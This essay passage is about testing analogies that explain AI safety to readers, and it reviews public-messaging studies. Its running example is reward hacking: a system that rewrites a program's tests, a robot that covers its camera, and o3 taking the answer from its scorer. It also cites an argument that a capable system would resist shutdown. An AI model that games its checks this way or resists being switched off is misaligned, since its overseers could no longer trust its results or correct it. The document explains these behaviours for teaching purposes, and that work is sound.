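A writer can list the false inferences an analogy invites, but she can't know which ones readers will draw without testing it on them. She may also be wrong about what readers know. Researchers at the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to explain social issues to the public, once compared the planet to the internet. Both consist of parts that depend on one another, so an unhealthy ocean could take the climate "offline". An article in Nonprofit Quarterly says the comparison failed in interview after interview because people who used the internet every day knew little about how it works.

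The researchers found this fault by talking to people in the street, which is cheap. Other faults show up only in an experiment with hundreds of readers. A writer can run the cheap tests first and pay for the expensive ones only if the analogy passes.

| Step | What the writer does | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks a few people to explain the source before they see the target | A source that readers know only by name |
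| 2 | Has them read the text aloud, retell its point and say what else must be true | Confusing wording, a missed point, false inferences she didn't expect |
| 3 | Asks factual, inference and trap questions, with a confidence rating for each | False inferences that readers don't mention, and how sure they are |
| 4 | Compares versions on randomly assigned readers | An analogy that works no better than literal text or another analogy |
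| 5 | Tests again after a delay or a retelling | Limits that readers forget, and points that get lost on the way |

Nobody has tested this sequence as a whole. Its parts come from survey research, science education and FrameWorks' work on social issues, not from studies of AI.

### Talking to a few readers

Suppose the writer is choosing between the pupil and the cobra bounty to explain reward hacking. For the pupil, she could ask, "How might someone get good marks without understanding the subject?" For the cobras, she could ask, "If a government paid for every dead cobra, what might people do?" If most people can't answer, her text will have to explain the source as well. She has to ask before they see anything about AI, because the text may teach them about the source and hide the fact that they didn't already know it.

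Readers' answers can also give a writer reason to keep a source she had doubts about. Some of FrameWorks' partners thought an orchestra was too elite a comparison for the education system, but most Americans turned out to know plenty about orchestras.

In the second step, people read the draft aloud, and the writer notes where they stumble or go back. She then takes the text away, asks them to explain its point, and finally asks, "What else must be true of the AI system?" This last question is the most useful because it lets her hear what readers infer. Someone who has read about the cobras might answer that the engineers should stop rewarding the system. She can follow up with "What makes you think so?" but not with "So does the system want the reward?", which could plant the idea. Some of these readers should be new, since anyone from the first step has already gone over the source.

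FrameWorks calls its version of this stage on-the-street interviews. *Weaving Skill Ropes* (Erard, 2013) describes how the institute looked for a metaphor to explain how people learn skills. Interviewers tried out 12 candidate metaphors in 72 ten-minute interviews, six for each. They asked people about learning, presented a metaphor, then asked the same questions again in different words. Two researchers independently analysed videos of the interviews.

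One candidate compared a skill to a muscle, a popular comparison in education. FrameWorks wanted people to think about teaching and opportunities to learn. People understood muscles very well, but what they knew about them led them to talk about willpower and individual effort instead, so the researchers dropped the comparison.

When an analogy makes its point but also misleads readers, a writer can sometimes make the same point with a different comparison. *Space to Think* (Kendall-Taylor and Haydon, 2014) reports 42 interviews about seven metaphors for the American criminal justice system. One metaphor compared the system to a hospital that is bad at triage, or sorting patients by what they need. This conveyed the inefficiency but also implied that criminals are sick. The researchers replaced the hospital with a bicycle stuck in one gear, which still conveys that different cases need different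 treatment.

How many readers does a writer need to talk to? If a proportion *p* of readers would misread the text in a particular way, the probability that at least one of *n* readers does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 30% of people misread an analogy in a particular way, the chance that at least one of five readers will do so is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If only 10% do, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, so a test with five readers will probably miss that misreading.

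Even these figures assume that she notices every misreading. Blair and Conrad (2011), in *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, studied the interviews that survey researchers use to find faults in draft questions. They add a second quantity, *d*, the chance that the interviewer notices a problem when it occurs:

1 − (1 − *d* × *p*)ⁿ

If the writer notices half of the misreadings, her chances with five readers fall to about 56% and 23%. Blair and Conrad also point out that someone who doesn't understand a question tends to get stuck, while someone who misunderstands it just answers. Readers who draw a false inference have misunderstood, so they are easy to miss.

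Blair and Conrad then checked how much small samples miss. They deliberately damaged the wording of 60 survey questions, and 90 interviews revealed 210 different problems. Random sets of five interviews revealed about 47 of them on average, less than a quarter. It took 20 interviews to reveal half and 50 to reveal about 80%. Small sets revealed a larger share of the serious problems than of the minor ones, though some serious ones appeared only in large sets.

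*Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a usability test with 60 people in which small samples did better. Some random sets of five people found 99% of the problems, but others found only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%. Blair and Conrad suggest that a fault in a computer interface tends to affect most users, while a survey question may cause problems only for people with a particular background. An analogy is probably more like the survey question, because readers' mistakes depend on what they already know about the source.

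A short passage has far fewer faults than 60 damaged questions, so five readers are still a good start. The writer can fix the faults they reveal, then try the new version on five more. But if all five seem to understand, she has only ruled out the most common misreadings.

### Questions that reveal an inference

In the third step, the writer asks readers directly about possible misreadings, which makes these easier to notice. Like Donnelly and McDaniel, she can ask factual questions, which the text answers explicitly, and inference questions, which it doesn't. She should add *trap questions*, inference questions for which the source suggests a wrong answer about the target.

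The questions below go with a passage about an AI system that rewrites a program's tests instead of repairing the program. None mentions pupils or cobras, so people can answer them whichever version they have read. Each question would have three options, but the table shows only the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

| Kind | Question | Right answer | Tempting wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
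| Factual | What did the engineers use to score the system? | How many tests the program passed | How few faults the program had |
| Factual | How did the system get a full score? | It rewrote the tests. | It repaired the program. |
| Inference | The engineers lock the tests and train the system again. The program passes them all. Can they be sure that it works? | No. The system may have found another shortcut. | Yes. The system can no longer cheat. |
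| Inference | A company scores an AI system by how many complaints it closes. The score is rising. What would best show whether customers are getting help? | Asking customers whether they still have the problem | Checking that the score keeps rising |
| Trap (pupil) | A cleaning robot scores better the less dirt its camera sees. After training, its score is nearly perfect. What must be true of the floor? | Nothing for certain. It may be as dirty as before. | It is at least a little cleaner. |
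| Trap (cobra) | The robot has learned to cover its camera. Must it want a high score to have learned this? | No. Training strengthens whatever raises the score. | Yes. Otherwise it would have no reason to do it. |

The first trap uses the fact that a pupil who memorises phrases usually picks up some of the subject. The second uses the breeders' desire for money.

After each answer, readers say whether they were guessing, unsure, fairly sure or sure. A wrong guess suggests that the text left a gap, which the writer can fill with more explanation. If the reader was sure of a wrong answer, that suggests a false inference, and the writer may need to state a limit or change the analogy's source. Each rating applies to a single answer that the writer can check, unlike a reader's general feeling that the text made sense.

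The writer also has to allow for guessing. If a proportion *k* of readers know the answer and the rest choose evenly among three options, the proportion who get it right is

*k* + (1 − *k*)/3

If a question has three options and readers who don't know the answer guess evenly, a score of 50% means that only 25% know it. A score of 65% means that about 48% do, so a modest rise in scores can mean that nearly twice as many readers have understood. But readers who fall for a trap question don't choose evenly. If clearly fewer than a third answer correctly, something is leading them to the wrong answer.

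She should also try the questions on a few people who haven't read any version. If most of them answer the complaints question correctly, it tests common sense, and she needs a harder one.

### Comparing versions

Good answers still don't show that the analogy helped, because readers might have done equally well without it. In the fourth step, the writer assigns readers at random to different versions. Everyone could start with this opening, made up for the purpose:

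> Engineers train an AI system to repair a faulty program. They score the system by how many automatic tests the program passes, and training strengthens whatever behavior raises the score. The system learns to rewrite the tests so that the program passes them all. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Each reader then gets one of four endings, all 50 words long:

| Version | Ending |
|---|---|
| Literal text | Engineers use the tests because a program that passes them usually works. But training responds to the score alone. If rewriting the tests raises the score as much as repairing the program does, training can strengthen either. The engineers then cannot tell from a high score which they have got. |
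| Pupil | It is like a pupil who does hundreds of practice papers and sees only her marks. She repeats whatever has earned marks before, and ends up writing stock phrases she cannot explain. The pupil is the AI system, her marks are the score, and the phrases are the rewritten tests. |
| Pupil with a limit | It is like a pupil who sees only her marks and ends up writing stock phrases she cannot explain. Her marks are the score, and the phrases are the rewritten tests. But a pupil usually learns something. A system can get a full score without doing any of its task. |
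| Cobras | It is like the story of a government that paid for dead cobras. People bred cobras, killed them and collected the money, while as many wild ones remained as before. The breeders are the AI system, the dead cobras are the score, and breeding them is like rewriting the tests. |

Many people may believe, even without an analogy, that a high score means at least some progress. The answers from readers of the literal version show how common that belief is. If readers of the pupil version are more likely to say that the floor must be cleaner, the pupil analogy is probably the cause. The two trap questions also serve as checks on each other, because the pupil analogy should mislead more readers on the question about the floor, and the cobra analogy should mislead more on the question about wanting a score. Gentner and Gentner similarly expected the water and crowd analogies to help with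 different circuits.

The stated limit addresses only the first trap. If it reduces mistakes about the floor but not about wanting, readers have corrected the error it names without becoming more careful in general. The third ending leaves out the practice papers to make room for the limit, and this omission might explain a lower score on the other inference questions. To check, a writer can also test a longer version that includes both, though she will have to allow for the effect of the extra length.

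Readers given the literal explanation may well score as high as the others on every kind of question. If so, the writer has no reason to keep either analogy.

To find out how many readers she needs, the writer has to decide what difference would matter to her. Suppose 50% of literal readers answer an inference question correctly, and she wants to know whether an analogy raises this to 65%. She wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (the test's *power*), and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm, in either direction, if it doesn't. The number of readers in each group is then approximately

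*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two proportions, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.50 and 0.65, this gives about 167. Slightly different versions of the formula give a few more, so she should plan for about 170 per group, or 680 for all four.

Detecting a smaller effect takes far more readers. She would need about 120 readers per group to detect a fall in false inferences from 30% to 15%, but about 385 per group to tell 50% from 60%.

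These numbers are for one comparison. If she compares each of the other three versions with the literal one, she has three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them raises the number of readers she needs from about 170 to 220 per group. She needs fewer readers if she decides beforehand which comparison matters most and treats the others as suggestions for later tests.

FrameWorks' experiments are about this size. In the one Erard describes, around 2,000 Americans took an online survey. Researchers assigned each person to read one of eight metaphors for learning or none, and asked 18 multiple-choice questions. They kept the paragraphs presenting the metaphors as similar as possible in other respects. All eight metaphor groups scored higher than the group without a metaphor, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. One of these metaphors compared learning to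 weaving a rope from several strands, and the other to building circuits.

Kendall-Taylor and Haydon tested five metaphors on 1,200 people, using 27 questions. The bicycle gears and a maze with too few exits did significantly better than both no metaphor and the two weakest metaphors. The comparison with the weakest metaphors is more informative for a writer, because readers in both groups had an explanation.

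Readers should also see each version as it will look in print, including any pictures. The metaphor in *The Resilience Scale* (Kendall-Taylor, 2012), which compares a child's development to a weighing scale, worked best with a picture, so a test of the words alone would have underestimated it.

### After a delay or a retelling

Readers who answer well straight away may not do so a month later. The pupils in May's experiment could explain fewer parts of a cell after three weeks, whichever text they had read. Later answers to the trap questions are especially useful, because Spiro and colleagues reported that students remember an analogy and forget its caveat. If that happens here, pupils who read the version that states the analogy's limit will do well on the question about the floor at first but later make the same mistake as the other pupils.

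She needs new questions for the second test, because some readers will remember the old ones. Instead of a cleaning robot, she could ask about a system that scores points for each fault it reports. She also needs to start with more readers. If four in ten don't come back, she needs about 285 per group to end up with 170.

Explanations also change when people pass them on. FrameWorks studies this with *persistence trials*, which resemble the children's game of telephone. As Erard describes them, each trial has six participants in three pairs:

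1. A researcher presents the metaphor to the first pair and discusses it with them for 15 to 20 minutes.
2. The first pair take five minutes to prepare, then teach it to the second pair.
3. The second pair answer questions about it and teach it to the third pair.
4. The third pair explain it to the first pair, who comment on how it has changed.

The researchers watch the recordings to see which words people keep, which parts they leave out, and whether they can use the metaphor to think about the subject. They ran five of these trials on the ropes and circuits metaphors, with 30 people in all, and chose the ropes.

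People can sometimes restore a part of an analogy that was lost in retelling. In one of Kendall-Taylor and Haydon's six trials, the second pair failed to pass on why a bicycle needs gears, but the third pair worked it out because they knew that gears help a cyclist on hills. FrameWorks calls this self-correction and counts it as a strength. However, people can only restore what is true of the source in this way. If a retelling drops the statement that an AI system may have done none of its task, people won't recover it from what they know about pupils, which will suggest the opposite.

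An analogy can stay intact when retold and still mislead listeners. The cobra story is easy to repeat, but people might remember the greedy breeders better than the point about scores. A persistence trial should therefore end with the trap questions.

A writer without a video crew can have each reader explain the passage by message to a second reader, who answers the questions without seeing the original. If the second readers do much worse than the first, she can check the messages to see what was lost.

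### Common faults

The most common mistake is to ask people whether they liked an explanation or think it would work. Research on persuasive messages shows why this is tempting. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought messages were and their attitudes, after correcting for measurement error. It concluded that such ratings are useful when choosing messages.

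*Message Pretesting Using Perceived Persuasiveness Measures* (2019) disputes this. A correlation across people between ratings and agreement doesn't show that the higher-rated message has the greater effect. Suppose a campaign's existing supporters rate both of its posters highly and agree with both, while opponents do neither. Ratings and agreement will then be correlated, even if the higher-rated poster changes fewer minds. The objection also applies to explanations, because keen readers may both enjoy an analogy and answer more questions correctly, even if an analogy they enjoy less would teach them more.

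Another fault is measuring agreement instead of understanding. Some of FrameWorks' survey questions ask which statement about skills people "most agree with", or which proposal would do most to improve education. A person could understand the rope metaphor perfectly and still think schools mainly need stricter rules. These questions are reasonable for FrameWorks, which wants to build support for reforms, but they don't measure whether readers have understood a claim they may reject. "How worried are you about reward hacking?" has the same problem. A better question is "Why might a system with a perfect score have failed at its task?", because someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated can still answer it correctly.

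To show that an analogy helps, a writer needs a comparison group that reads an equally long literal text, as in Meinsma and colleagues' experiment on quantum physics. FrameWorks' control group read no explanation. Researchers only asked them to think briefly about skills and learning before they answered. Readers of a metaphor therefore had a paragraph of information that the control group lacked, and any decent paragraph might have raised their scores. A group that reads nothing is still useful for showing what people know beforehand.

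Colleagues are convenient but poor test readers, because someone who works on AI safety can answer the trap questions from her own knowledge and may not notice that the passage suggests a different answer. Colleagues can still check that the writer's account of AI is accurate, and FrameWorks consults professionals early on to ask whether they could imagine using a metaphor in their work. For everything else, the writer needs outsiders. Kendall-Taylor and Haydon excluded people who worked in criminal justice or public safety from their first interviews. A writer can similarly begin by asking people what reward hacking means and excluding those who know.

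Language models are even more convenient, since a writer can tell one to act as a hundred different newcomers. But they tend not to make the same mistakes people do. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compared answers from models playing schoolchildren with over 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6. The models easily answered inference questions that real pupils found hard. A writer who relied on them could wrongly conclude that her passage was clear.

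Simulated readers also give up their mistakes too easily. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving* (2026), seven models played students with particular misconceptions. A realistic student should be more likely to change her answer when feedback addresses her misconception, but the models changed theirs about equally often whatever the feedback. Almost any correction would seem to work on such readers, so they can't show whether a stated limit corrects a false inference.

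Other studies have also found that models respond differently from people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that GPT-4o lacked some human biases and added its own, so the simulation led to different conclusions from an experiment with people. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), six models imitated 391 British participants who had read online comments. The models changed their opinions more often than the real participants but by smaller amounts, and they couldn't rank the comments by how convincing people found them.

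*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) acknowledges several studies in which models' answers matched people's, but also shows that different models can respond quite differently to the same material. A writer who doesn't already have human answers can't tell which model's answers to trust. More capable models may not solve the problem, since the better a model understands a text, the harder it is to get it to respond like someone who misreads it.

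A model can still help her prepare the test. She can ask it to list the wrong conclusions a newcomer might draw from the pupil analogy, then turn the most plausible ones into trap questions for real readers.

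## What tests of AI analogies and messages have found

The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) is a guide for campaigners and experts who want the public to see how AI can reproduce a society's biases. Suppose police make many arrests in Black neighbourhoods because they patrol them heavily. A program that learns from arrest records will predict more crime there, and police who follow its predictions will patrol there even more. The researchers tested metaphors for this problem on Americans, first in interviews and then in surveys. They published the wording and some of the results in a methods supplement.

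### Echoes and amplifiers

In December 2022, FrameWorks tried seven metaphors in 50 online interviews:

- An amplifier, steroids and a telescope each make something stronger or larger, as AI can with the biases in its data.
- A film plot, a credit score and a rigged game explain how AI makes predictions. Viewers can tell who the villain is from the way he looks, for example, and AI can pick up human prejudices too.
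- A router saw, which cuts grooves in wood, goes further and further off course if someone sets it up wrongly.

Interviewees understood the amplifier metaphor well enough to apply it to AI, and it led them to suggest remedies such as regulation and better training for programmers. FrameWorks doesn't publish how they responded to the other six metaphors. Those results would be useful, because a writer can learn as much from a metaphor that failed, like the institute's earlier comparison of skills to muscles. The router saw may have failed because few people know how to set one up, and steroids because they made people think of cheating, but these are guesses.

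FrameWorks then ran three surveys, with 1,557, 2,931 and 3,379 American adults. It randomly assigned people to read one short message or nothing, asked how much they agreed with statements such as "Algorithms can't be biased," and combined the answers into scores. The table gives the published results for the two metaphors FrameWorks recommends, as a percentage change from the group that read nothing.

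| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75 (not significant) |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50 (significant) |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −3.99 (significant) |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57 (marginal, between the 5% and 10% levels) |

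Both echo messages used the same metaphor, but only the one about power had a clear effect. FrameWorks advises writers to combine the metaphor with a passage about power, but nobody read that passage without a metaphor, so the passage alone may have produced the effect.

The amplifier results have a similar problem. Those messages also told readers, in literal terms, that AI finds patterns in data and can't recognise biased results. As in the institute's survey on skills, the control group read nothing, so the literal text may account for the difference. In FrameWorks' third survey, one echo message and one amplifier message were almost identical apart from the metaphor. Comparing them directly would have shown whether the choice of metaphor mattered, but the supplement doesn't include that comparison.

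Messages without a metaphor seem to have worked just as well. Two of these described the people who choose the data, build the system and check its results, and they reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans by 4.42% and 6.23%. The largest published change, 7.24%, came from messages that said AI is only as good as its data. These figures concern different beliefs, so they don't show that literal text works better, but they give little reason to think the metaphors added much.

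Some of the effects may also be due to chance. The third survey compared 14 messages with the control group on at least five sets of questions, which makes at least 70 comparisons. If no message had an effect, three or four out of 70 comparisons would still be significant at the 5% level on average, and FrameWorks doesn't mention correcting for this. It also used the amplifier metaphor in four messages but published only one pair of results for it. The surveys also tested two other metaphors, which compared AI to mining and to shredding data and taping it back together, but the results for both are missing.

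The surveys are also old. FrameWorks says they took place between July 2022 and March 2023, though it also says that group discussions in August 2023 helped shape the messages.

Most importantly, the project was about bias rather than alignment. An echo is a good analogy for bias because it repeats what somebody has already said. In reward hacking, a system does something nobody asked for, so a reader who thought of an echo would look for the fault in the wrong place.

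### Reassurance from "AI isn't conscious"

FrameWorks also advises writers to add that AI "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In interviews and group discussions, some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. The statement seemed to reassure them, and they began to talk about AI as a technology that people control. FrameWorks doesn't say how many people changed their minds.

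It counts the change as a success. Its researchers had found that the public tends to see AI as a force opposed to humanity, which hides the people who choose the data and decide how to use the results. They also think talk of a takeover distracts from harms that are already happening. Someone who fears AI only because she imagines a being with ambitions of its own has good reason to be less afraid once she learns that it isn't one.

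Many alignment researchers would call the same reassurance a false inference, because their argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious. Russell expects a capable system to resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task if it were off. When o3 took the correct answer from the scoring system instead of calculating it, the program was useless whether or not o3 was aware of anything. The readers who felt reassured were probably reasoning from people, whose ambitions do come with awareness, so they stopped worrying once they stopped comparing AI to a person.

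Both sides can be right, because a reader can give up a bad reason for a belief without learning whether the belief is true. A writer who wants to correct the first mistake without causing the second can add: "A system doesn't have to be conscious to do something that nobody wants."

FrameWorks itself noticed that people may also wrongly conclude that a machine without human failings must be objective, so it recommends explaining bias alongside the statement about consciousness. It could address the question of control in the same way, but that would bring back the fears it wanted to calm.

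### Words that make AI sound human

Much of the language about AI compares it to a person, as when a journalist writes that a model "thinks" or "decides". Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such words change readers' opinions. They took published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films, and edited each into two versions. In one, readers were told that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and in the other that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

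Americans recruited online read seven or eight pages in one of two versions. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works, and whether it is good for society. Another group read articles that warned of catastrophe. After exclusions, 815 people remained, 97 of them in the catastrophe group.

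Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means that the results are ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can also provide evidence that there is no effect. When the researchers combined the results for the two technologies, they found evidence of no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures, and the result for the last was inconclusive. For language models alone, they found evidence of no difference on seven measures and inconclusive results on five. On the remaining measure, whether people expect AI to match human teachers, they found weak evidence of an effect.

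The articles about catastrophe did change some opinions. After reading them, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000) and had less faith in safety testing (about 37). The results for their views on whether people might lose control of AI were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues conclude that the content of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the test of style was stricter. It compared the human-like wording with another version of the same text, while the test of content compared the catastrophe group only with its own earlier answers.

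The experiment provides less evidence about understanding, because the researchers excluded the 85 readers who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, and the wording may have confused some of them. Among readers of the articles on language models, 25 of 200 failed this check with the human-like wording and 38 of 200 failed without it. If anything, the human-like version was easier to follow, but the difference could be due to chance.

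Measuring people's opinions can also fail to detect a false inference. Someone may conclude from the word "decides" that a system knows what it is doing, yet not change her opinion about doctors losing their jobs.

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, arguing that the way people describe AI affects how they understand it and what they allow it to do. They point out that even "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents the program as a speaker. Their article reviews other people's work and reports no new experiment. Hou and colleagues accept that such wording might have an effect over months or years, which a single reading session couldn't show. For now, a writer who occasionally says that a model "thinks" probably needn't worry about changing readers' opinions, but she should still check what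 they infer.

### The comparisons people choose themselves

People also already have their own comparisons for AI before they read anything. For *From tools to thieves* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues asked Americans to complete a sentence beginning "AI is like" and explain their answer. They collected 11,790 usable metaphors between May 2023 and August 2024, and used software to help sort most of them into 20 groups. The most common were tool and brain (10% each), search engine (9%), and assistant and robot (8% each), while thief accounted for only 0.5%.

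Some of the less common answers matter more to a writer on AI safety. About 4% of people compared AI to a genie, a wizard or a fortune-teller, mostly because of its seemingly magical powers. Writers use the genie to make almost the opposite point, that a wish can go wrong even when the genie grants it, and they can't rely on readers to think of that part of the story. Another 2% compared AI to an animal. One of them described showing a dog a trick and rewarding it until it improved, which is the picture that the word "reward" suggests.

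Over the period, people's metaphors became 34% more human-like and 41% warmer, according to the software that scored them. They also became 8% less likely to suggest competence. "Teacher" and "friend" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. The data end in August 2024, so they can't show how people see today's systems.

The metaphors also correlated with people's attitudes toward AI. Age, gender, ethnicity, the date and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variation in how much people trusted AI and 10% of the variation in how willing they were to use it. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised these figures to 21% and 18%. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief trusted it less. But participants came up with the comparisons themselves, and someone who already distrusts AI is more likely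 to call it a thief, so the study doesn't show that a metaphor changes trust. Cheng and colleagues also told participants that accuracy wasn't the point, so the answers are a poor guide to what people know about how AI works.

### Arguments about catastrophe

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four informal polls from 2024 that tested whole arguments on about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose most of its power. Then they read one of eleven short arguments and estimated it again.

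In the first poll, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. If everyone who changed an estimate had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in only about one in 80 polls, so the drop is probably real. Many of those who became less worried said they had found the argument fairly compelling. The pollsters eventually suspected that the counterarguments they had listed under each argument had caused the drop. When they removed these from later polls, estimates went up overall. The cause is still less certain than the drop itself, because the pollsters compared separate polls instead of randomly assigning people to see counterarguments or not.

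Even without counterarguments, the effect was small. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates and 15% lowered them, and the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. People also gave much lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they entered a number themselves.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. The pollsters introduced it as a reason why AI might threaten humanity, but it said only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. People rated it the third most compelling, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates. This is a good reason not to choose an analogy by asking readers how compelling it is. AI Impacts asked participants whether they understood the argument, but doesn't report their answers.

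Experts may be harder to influence. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people who worked on AI or had published research on it. He randomly assigned each of them to read one of three warnings about technology or, as a control, a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. None of the warnings changed people's beliefs significantly. However, only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the survey could have detected only a large effect.

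One of the warnings was an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine*, where Russell mentions the genie and King Midas. Experts found it the most plausible of the readings. This fits an earlier study by Gates and Burns from 2022, which Field summarises as finding that machine learning researchers preferred technical AI safety readings by other machine learning researchers to more philosophical writing. Russell is the author of a leading AI textbook, so his reputation may have influenced the experts as much as his explanation did.

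A speaker at a book talk can answer the audience's doubts, which a short text can't do. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed people who came to hear Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, then Kestin, who teaches physics there, put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 filled in the survey both before and after the event.

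Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but people chose from broad ranges and the median moved up by only one range. In all, 29 people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 didn't change them. Of the 15 who said they had known only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them.

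The survey had no comparison group. People might have given higher answers after any hour spent thinking about AI disasters, or because they knew what the speaker hoped to hear. Kestin and Soares mention the risk of social pressure and that people chose to attend an event with an alarming title. It also matters that one of the authors was the speaker.

Confidence also rose, by 0.30 points on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had known only a little. Newcomers may have felt surer because they understood more after an hour of discussion, or because a familiar analogy can make people confident about a topic they can't explain. Nobody tested their understanding, but a few questions about the argument before and after the talk would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

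### Messages meant to prompt action

People can believe a risk is real and do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would lead people to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and tested them on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

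Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle, above those about inequality, mental health and extinction. Extinction ranked last overall and last or second to last in most groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

This method is good at ranking messages, but it doesn't show how well any of them works. Even if all 18 messages would move people to act, one would still come last. The three messages about extinction are also a small sample of what someone could write on the subject. One unpopular message, about a chatbot that was a good therapist until its user began to doubt what was real, lowered the overall result for the mental health theme.

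The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers far from their own lives. The survey didn't test these explanations, though they may be correct. No one actually signed a petition, either. In the researchers' own focus groups, people worried about their jobs but rarely thought of political action, because they often felt it was up to them to retrain. So the most popular theme may not be the one that gets people to act.

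Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want more public pressure for AI regulation, so it makes sense for them to look for a popular message. But if a writer is trying to explain a claim about extinction and readers don't find it compelling, explaining unemployment instead doesn't solve her problem.

### Understanding, belief and willingness to act

| What researchers measured | Study | How they measured it |
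|---|---|---|
| Understanding | FrameWorks, pilot survey | 250 people rated nine statements about AI before and after reading a literal definition |
| Belief | FrameWorks, main surveys | Agreement with statements about bias and about how AI works |
| Belief | Hou and colleagues | Opinions before and after reading |
| Belief | AI Impacts | Estimated risk before and after an argument |
| Belief | Field | Agreement with nine statements before and after reading |
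| Belief | Kestin and Soares | Estimated risk, confidence and priority before and after a talk |
| Existing views | Cheng and colleagues | People's own metaphors, their trust in AI and their willingness to use it |
| Preference | Gates and Burns | Which readings researchers preferred |
| Willingness to act | Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people picked as most compelling |

The only result on understanding is weak. In FrameWorks' pilot survey, people's answers improved after they read that AI finds patterns in large amounts of data. But everyone read some version of this definition, so there was no comparison group. Some of the survey's statements, such as "AI is designed to search for patterns in data", also repeated what people had just read, so they could agree from memory without inferring anything.

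None of these studies tested whether readers understood an analogy for alignment. Field came closest, because he used a text by Russell, but he asked experts whether they found it convincing and what they believed afterwards. He could have tested their understanding by asking whether an AI system has to misunderstand people's wishes to act against them.
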